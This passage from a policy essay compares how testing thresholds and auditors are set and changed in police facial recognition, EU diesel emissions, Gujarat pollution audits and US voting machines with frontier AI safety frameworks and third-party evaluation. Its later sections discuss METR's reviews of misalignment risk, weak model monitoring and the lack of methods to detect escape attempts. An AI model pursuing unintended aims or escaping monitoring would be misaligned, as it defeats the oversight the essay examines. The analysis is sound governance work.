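|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Which tests predict a harm | Which harms count |
| Whom to test | How many people a test needs to reveal a given error | Which groups need separate protection |
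| Margin for error | What a result supports at each confidence level | How sure is sure enough |
| Threshold | How probable the harm is, given the result | How bad each kind of mistake is |
| Several risks together | How the risks interact | Whether a good result can make up for a bad one |

Examiners are familiar with the last row. Suppose the pass marks are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, and a student scores 20 and 36. The student passes if the marks are added together and fails if each subject must be passed separately. Zieky and Perie think adding makes sense in many school subjects, but not in a language test, where good reading can't make up for being unable to speak. Frontier developers have no settled practice. Ziosi and colleagues report that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. They also find that developers often leave out the safety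 margins that regulatory documents require, which means they are making a decision about the third row without saying so.

Khlaaf and Myers West's 2025 paper on military uses of AI, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuses AI companies and safety organisations of taking over decisions about acceptable risk and so "subverting democratic processes". The complaint is fair when a company decides how bad a mistake would be and presents the answer as a technical result. It goes too far if applied to everything developers do, since much of their work belongs in the middle column and few outsiders could do it as well.

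Exam boards' practice suggests a workable order, in which policymakers say what the test is for, experts propose a threshold, and policymakers adopt or change it and record their reasons. For a frontier model, a public body could decide how much worse it is to pass an unsafe model than to fail a safe one, and set the confidence level, before anyone sees the results. Experts could then calculate what the results would have to show. If the public body's decision implied a limit of one in a million, it would also have to say what evidence it would accept besides tests, because three million automated prompts are not equivalent to that many independent attackers.

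## What happens to a line when it costs someone something

Setting a threshold before the results come in helps only if nobody changes it afterwards. Keeping it fixed is easy while every product passes, but harder once it stops a police force from finding suspects, a carmaker from selling cars or a developer from releasing a model, particularly if the party that loses out can change the threshold or put pressure on whoever can.

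### Police face searches in the UK

UK police can take a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, and search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the software from the German company Cognitec, and police run about 25,000 searches a month.

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had found the bias in a review. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the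 share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the higher threshold lasted only a month.

At 25,000 searches a month, that drop would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a result, so the forces' objection is understandable. But the percentages count every search that returned someone, whether or not it was the right person. Of every 100 searches, 42 stopped producing a result. If 30 of those results had pointed to the right person, the police lost many correct matches. If only 3 had, the higher threshold mostly spared officers from checking the wrong people. The council's figures don't show which is closer to the truth, though the police could find out by rerunning searches from solved cases at both settings.

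### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's full study of the software, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers added some of these to a database of about 180,000 "filler" images from real custody records, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

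| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Without any threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Almost all its errors came from searches for people who were not in the database.

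A false positive harms the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, and that stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person in the crime-scene picture. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of arrests in the three ethnic groups, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 9% of the wrong top matches. Asian men's share would rise from 7% to 27%, and White men's would fall from 69% to 29%.

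A threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives, but the software still found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. The test photographs were generally good, and the laboratory warned that a force might need to adjust the threshold for worse images. A setting that misses 8% of true matches in the laboratory could miss many more on a dark street, so the forces may have been right that the threshold lost them real leads.

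Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the police's threshold, the software would return a true match in over 99% of searches where one existed. In the laboratory's results, a threshold of 0.85 falls short of that figure and one of 0.8 only just reaches it. The police were therefore probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the study found large differences in false positives. The *Summary* describes these differences as a bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

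The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not know either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". By then, more than a year had passed since the police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again, so the ICO had no chance to object at the time.

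### The police's case and what inspectors found

The police have a serious argument for the lower setting. A missed match may leave a rapist free to attack somebody else, while a wrong match can be discarded by the trained operator who first compares the faces or the investigating officer who then reviews the result. Both should look for other evidence before anyone acts. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and had asked the police inspectorate to look into the existing system.

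This argument depends on the human reviewers, as did a similar argument the Court of Appeal rejected in *Bridges*. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe a case where the review failed. Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, arrested for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. He spent almost ten hours in custody. Choudhury has a beard, and he thought the clean-shaven man in the footage looked about ten years younger. The force said its officers had made their own visual assessment, but it also told him the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software. His photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

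The inspectorate's report in November 2026 suggests that the problem was wider than one arrest. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. Some had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

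According to the inspectorate's figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That rate is hard to reconcile with a threshold anywhere near as strict as the one that produced 14%. The rise from 56% does not prove that anyone lowered the threshold further, because the kinds of pictures that officers submit may have changed since 2024.

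A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced a law to govern the technology. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog will take over the work of several existing bodies and have powers to enforce standards. These changes would make it much harder to reverse a safeguard in secret.

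However, ministers will write the code of practice that the watchdog enforces, though they must consult the watchdog. The Home Office would help decide how much bias is acceptable in software it buys for the police, and its announcement gives no figure. The announcement also says the new algorithm will be available to forces from 2027, although the Home Office had earlier expected it to be in operation in 2026. By 2027, the police will have used the biased software for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the problem.

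Live cameras, which scan passers-by, have a better record. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use different software for these, made by NEC. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for them and found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups at a match threshold of 0.6, and no false alerts at 0.64. The Metropolitan Police now says openly that it uses 0.64. The two products score similarity on different scales, so the lower number does not mean a laxer setting than Cognitec's 0.8. The police also give up less by using a strict setting here, because a watchlist contains thousands of faces rather than millions and produces fewer false matches to begin with.

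Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that another force, Essex Police, paused its use of the cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. The ICO, which in this case knew what was happening, made the pause public. So the police do not always choose leads over fairness, although it may be easier for them to do so when no regulator is watching.

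### Diesel cars in the EU

The EU has had the same argument in public. Its law limits the nitrogen oxides from a new diesel car to 80 milligrams per kilometre. For years manufacturers had to meet that limit only in a laboratory, and many cars emitted several times as much on the road. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. The EU was already planning to test cars on the road with portable instruments, and had to decide what result would pass.

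In late October, less than six weeks after the scandal broke, a committee of officials from the member states kept the limit of 80 milligrams but agreed to multiply it for road tests. New models could emit up to 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) from September 2017, and up to 1.5 times (120 milligrams) from January 2020. The European Commission had proposed stricter multipliers.

The Commission justified the later multiplier as an allowance for errors in the portable instruments. If that allowance was right, instrument error explains 40 of the 88 extra milligrams that the committee permitted in 2017. The other 48 were a concession on cost that gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars, which may have been reasonable.

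The multiplier also made the rules stricter in practice. A car that emitted 320 milligrams on the road had been legal if it passed in the laboratory, but under the new rule it would fail. Carpenter and Moss would probably call this weak capture at most, since the public was better off with the road test and its generous multiplier than with no road test.

Opponents could see what the committee had done and had several chances to undo it. In February 2016 a motion in the European Parliament to block the multiplier failed by 317 votes to 323. Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which wanted to keep dirty cars off their streets, then sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to raise the limit. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018. It found that the Commission, acting with a committee, could not change an essential part of a law that the Parliament and the member states had passed. The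 court did not find that 2.1 was too high.

The Court of Justice overturned the cities' victory in January 2022, on appeal by the Commission, Germany and Hungary. It held that the cities could not bring the case because the rule did not directly affect their power to restrict traffic. The court therefore never decided whether the Commission had been entitled to change the limit. People who breathed the exhaust had even weaker grounds to bring a case than the cities did.

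The Commission still lowered the multiplier, reducing the allowance for instrument error from 50% to 43% and adopting one of 10% in 2023. It had tied the allowance to the accuracy of the instruments, so it had little reason to keep a large one once they improved. The extra room for manufacturers had an end date from the start. Both concessions were therefore easier to remove than a permanent change to the limit would have been.

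### Frontier AI frameworks

AI companies can change their thresholds more easily than the police or the EU can change theirs, because no outsider has to agree. They have revised them often, and the table lists some of the most important changes.

| Company and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended a level of security for each capability threshold, but said its own adoption might depend on other developers | Both |
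| OpenAI, April 2025 | Replaced a ban on releasing models above "medium" risk with a rule that allows release if safeguards are good enough | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its stronger security standard had to stop | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter |
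| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its general promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Began regular reports on the overall risk from its models | Tighter |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Extended monitoring to all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools | Tighter |

Anthropic's 2026 revision is the clearest case of a company making a promise conditional on what its rivals do. Semafor describes the old policy as requiring the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. A board member wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

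When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had "learned a great deal" about the benefits and shortcomings of its policy. But in the policy, it attributes the main change to competition, which it calls a "collective action problem", rather than to anything it learned about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

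That timing can be read in two ways. A company that expects to break a promise treats the public better by withdrawing it openly than by breaking it later. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to bind Anthropic even when the company had something to lose by keeping it. Since October 2024, an escape clause in the policy had let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 version reversed the default, so Anthropic now promises to hold back only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

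Analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their initial reaction to the revision was "rather negative". They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections, and that it had promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same. The company had changed one level of security, designed to resist thieves with the resources of a state, from a requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. So the revision removed promises about the future more than it removed existing protections.

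The May 2025 change was smaller but looks worse. Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Insiders are hard to defend against, and it may have been sensible to concentrate on other thieves first. But if Anthropic had reached this view on the merits, it could have made the change months earlier or delayed the release until outsiders had time to respond.

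### OpenAI's rewrite and its pause

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, divided risk into low, medium, high and critical. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk. Under the April 2025 version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would check that the risk had really changed and tell the public before relaxing a requirement in response to a rival.

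OpenAI's old Preparedness Framework scored a model's risk after safeguards, so a very capable model could still count as medium risk if its safeguards worked well. The new one rates the model's ability and then asks separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this structure "more sensible" but objected that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be in the safeguards. On that reading, OpenAI had improved how it organised the decision but made it harder for anyone to prove that it had decided wrongly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, promised "stronger requirements" for judging whether safeguards were sufficient.

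OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it could deal with the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society would have to respond to some kinds of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice by then required every signatory to consider. The two companies had access to much the same research, so new evidence alone is unlikely to explain why they moved in opposite directions.

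While testing Astra before release, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. It applied the stricter rules without waiting for proof, as FIDO's treatment of uncertain results would also have required.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had contributed to the decision. Monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

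The episode counts against the view that a company will always move a threshold that gets in its way. OpenAI could have saved a good deal of money by using the discretion companies have to judge Astra just below Critical. However, it released the model less than four weeks after the first announcement, and OpenAI itself decided how long the pause should last and when the safeguards were ready. It has also said it will revise the framework again.

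Anthropic also decided to delay training its next model, though none of its own rules seems to have required the delay. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, as these two companies did within a few months of each other. But outsiders cannot plan around a pause that depends on how a company's leaders currently view the competition.

### Telling learning from retreat

A company or agency that never revised its thresholds would be acting irresponsibly, since the early ones rested on very little evidence. A revision counts as learning if the new evidence would convince someone with nothing to gain from the change, and as a retreat if the only new fact is that the old threshold has become burdensome. The police forces' complaint about lost leads could fit either description. If most of the lost matches were correct, the threshold is a bad one, but if most were wrong, it is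 working as intended.

The best evidence would come from applying the old and new rules to the same case. The police could do this with solved crimes. OpenAI could publish the score Astra would have received, after safeguards, under its 2023 framework. If that score was medium, the rewrite made no difference to the release. If it was high, OpenAI released a model it had once promised to hold back, and could explain what it had learned since. When Anthropic rewords a threshold and calls the change a clarification, as it did with CB-2, it could show that no past verdict would have been different.

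A threshold change made just before a product would have failed deserves more suspicion than one made a year earlier. For this reason, it is a bad sign that xAI's final framework left out the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded in the draft. But people learn most about a threshold when they first try to apply it, so a late change may be an honest one. Whoever changes the threshold can remove much of the doubt by keeping the old one for the product already under test and applying the new one only to the next.

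A series of changes to a rule is more informative than any single change. If honest corrections were as likely to tighten a rule as to loosen it, five changes in a row would all loosen it only about 3% of the time. The companies' record is mixed, because they have added duties to test, monitor and report, while the promises they have weakened are mostly promises to stop. They may have learned how hard the risks are to measure, or they may be giving up the commitments that would burden them most. The record fits both explanations equally well.

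It also matters whether a loosened rule includes conditions for tightening it again. The allowance for diesel instruments did, and it shrank. Anthropic's policy has a similar provision. The company says it will follow its stricter recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in such a situation. Independent inspections of all the leading developers could supply that information, and Anthropic would then have a much weaker excuse for keeping the looser rule.

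Outsiders can use any of this evidence only if they hear about a change in time. The police reversed theirs in private, and journalists had to expose it. The EU gave its Parliament a chance to block the diesel multiplier before it took effect. AI companies publish their revisions, but Anthropic promises to do so only on or before the day they take effect. California gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. A developer can therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards. A law that delayed any loosening until some weeks after its publication would put very little burden on a developer acting in good faith, and could exempt changes that make a rule stricter.

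## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the tester

A company can publish a threshold, leave it unchanged and still avoid being held to it if the tester depends on the company. NIST avoids much of this problem in face recognition because it charges developers nothing and tests their software on photographs they have never seen. In many other fields, the firm being tested picks the tester, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same tester next year, so a tester who wants the work has a reason to report a pass.

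This is usually hard to prove, because nobody knows what an honest tester would have reported. In one case, researchers went back and measured it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's more polluting plants to file an audit every year. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking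 all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half at random and put them under new rules.

| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
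| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The legal limits on pollution stayed the same for both groups, so any difference between them had to come from the testing.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. If an industry-friendly regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below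 it. The researchers concluded that the auditors had made up figures.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported 29 percentage points more readings as within the limits than the colleges did. Under the new rules, the excess fell to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up for the new scheme.

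About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic waste in water that a plant discharged without further treatment, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

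However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The researchers explain that the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Plant owners cared about staying below the level at which they might lose power, and honest audits helped enforce that level but did little to enforce the legal limit.

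### What the experiment cannot separate

Plants under the new rules got random assignment, central pay and re-checks together, with accuracy pay added in the second year. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show whether a central pool would work without re-checks, or re-checks without a central pool. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. A plant could still secretly pay its auditor if the fee were fixed but nobody re-checked the work, and a lenient auditor would still attract more customers if there were re-checks but no random assignment.

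There is some weaker evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Auditors working under those rules reported sharply more pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors whom the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where the plant still chose and paid them. The researchers call this finding tentative, but it matters for AI because re-checks may be easier to introduce than a new way of paying.

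How often to re-check depends on how many products an auditor handles. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified every report, and each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, the team would have less than a 4% chance of avoiding re-checks entirely. At the same re-check rate, a tester who falsified the results for three AI models a year would avoid them about half the time. A scheme for frontier AI models would therefore have to re-check nearly every major release. However, a second team can run the same test on the same saved version of a model, whereas the smoke from a chimney changes from day to day.

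The plants were small or medium-sized and came from one Indian state, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. I would not expect the 80% figure to hold in other settings. But the experiment does show that test figures can mean very little even when the limit stays the same, the law requires testing and the tester is qualified.

### Voting machines in the United States

American voting machines are a case where the government began to check the testers without changing how they were paid. From the 1990s, an association of state election directors approved voting systems based on tests by a few private laboratories. The vendor chose the laboratory, paid it and received a confidential report.

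In 2002 Congress created the Election Assistance Commission and assigned it to accredit laboratories that test voting machines, with NIST assessing their competence. Ciber, which had tested the software in most of the country's electronic voting machines, applied. Federal assessors found that it was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had run all the required tests. In summer 2006 the commission refused Ciber interim accreditation, which barred it from approving new machines. The public learned of this only in January 2007, after the November elections.

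For years, only the vendors paid for Ciber's testing, and a vendor has little reason to complain about a missing test that its machine might have failed. The problem came out when an organization that was not a customer asked to see the records. Nobody showed that Ciber had skipped tests to please a vendor.

Under the federal scheme, the commission decides whether a system passes, and it publishes the test plans and reports. It can also suspend a laboratory, as it did with SysTest in October 2008 after NIST's accreditation programme found faults in the company's test methods and staff training. But manufacturers still choose among the accredited laboratories and pay them directly. A 2007 bill by Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey would have required manufacturers to pay into an escrow account and the commission to pick the laboratory, at random as far as practicable. Congress did not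 pass the bill, which closely resembled the scheme that began in Gujarat two years later.

A better-supervised laboratory can still apply a weak test. In 2007 California asked university researchers to attack three voting systems that had passed the national tests, and they found serious security flaws in all three. The official standards required little protection against such attacks, so the laboratories may have tested honestly against poor standards, a problem that changing who paid them would not have fixed.

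### The White House Accord

Frontier AI companies are now choosing auditors under a promise to the US president. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that company leaders had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it would involve internal risk reviews and external auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

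The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
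| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The companies will write the standards themselves, and they must hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor who negotiates a contract in December may not know what she will be checking. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

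Audit firms have complained that the accord is too vague about who may do the work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that required them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

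Both firms may be right even though, as Stigler would have predicted, they have an interest in rules that shut out cheaper rivals. In Gujarat, the price of an audit had fallen below the cost of doing one, and an auditor who took every measurement would have struggled to compete.

Illinois will go further than the voluntary accord from 2028, when state law starts to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A legal requirement does not by itself make audits honest. It didn't in Gujarat, where plants had to be audited and the regulator could close any plant that filed no report. Illinois also sets no pass threshold, so auditors will have to work largely with thresholds that the developer chose.

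### Anthropic's terms for its evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This test of independence is more specific than the accord, although Anthropic also decides who meets the test.

Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too big to depend on one client's audit fees. But in December 2025 the two companies announced an Accenture business group that helps Accenture's customers adopt Anthropic's models, so a harsh report could hurt Accenture's own sales.

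METR relies on donations, and its policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. It depends on the companies mainly for access, because it cannot review a company's private evidence unless the company hands it over.

### What METR found in October

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed its own models and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the rating had been "very low" before.

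Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion may not hold for the next model or two.

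The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. An unused veto can still restrain a reviewer, but a review this critical suggests that the veto did not restrain these reviewers much.

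### Whether outsiders know enough to judge

Developers' best argument for setting their own thresholds is that outsiders know too little about the models. METR's reviews partly test this argument, and they count against it.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Much of that evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reviewer with the survey responses could catch that mistake without knowing the model as well as its developer does.

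METR had much better access in the autumn. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders with enough evidence can thus judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, and the developer may not welcome their conclusion.

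The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. When insiders are also unsure, their closeness to the model is a weaker reason to let them decide. Insiders also miss things; the security blogger reports that Anthropic was late to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

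The public has less to go on than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, with little more evidence than before to check METR's conclusions against.

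Redaction has not always been such an obstacle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of four developers, said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public.

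### How independent METR is

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

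| METR's work | What METR can see | What Anthropic can do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part (it did neither) |
| Study of research speed, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information (it redacted a lot) |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Redact in set categories, with no veto |

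In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that these improvements do not address the main problems: METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

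METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, and its reviews do not seem lenient. But in Gujarat the same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, which is a reason not to rely on a tester's good character. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked the findings, though it would have to explain why to a public that now expects the reports.

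Auditors may also have less to check than the word "audit" suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In Gujarat, two teams could take readings from the same pipe with the same instrument a few days apart, and a large gap between the readings was good evidence that somebody had cheated. But two evaluators who disagree about misalignment may both be honest. An independent tester guards against deliberately skewed results, but independence does not provide a reliable way to measure misalignment.

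### The reply from accounting

Defenders of company-paid audits can point out that listed companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books, and investors still rely on the accounts. On this view, the fee does little harm because an accountant who signs false accounts can lose a licence or face a ruinous lawsuit. AI auditors could face the same risks.

The evidence for this is mixed. Gujarat's auditors already had licences, which required relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Many still invented readings, so the threat of losing a licence did not work when hardly anyone looked at the reports. The tentative finding about re-checked auditors supports a narrower claim, that a licence keeps company-paid auditors honest if somebody regularly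 repeats their work.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a licence, a reputation and a great deal to lose in court when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US Congress responded by creating an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them, but it left companies paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

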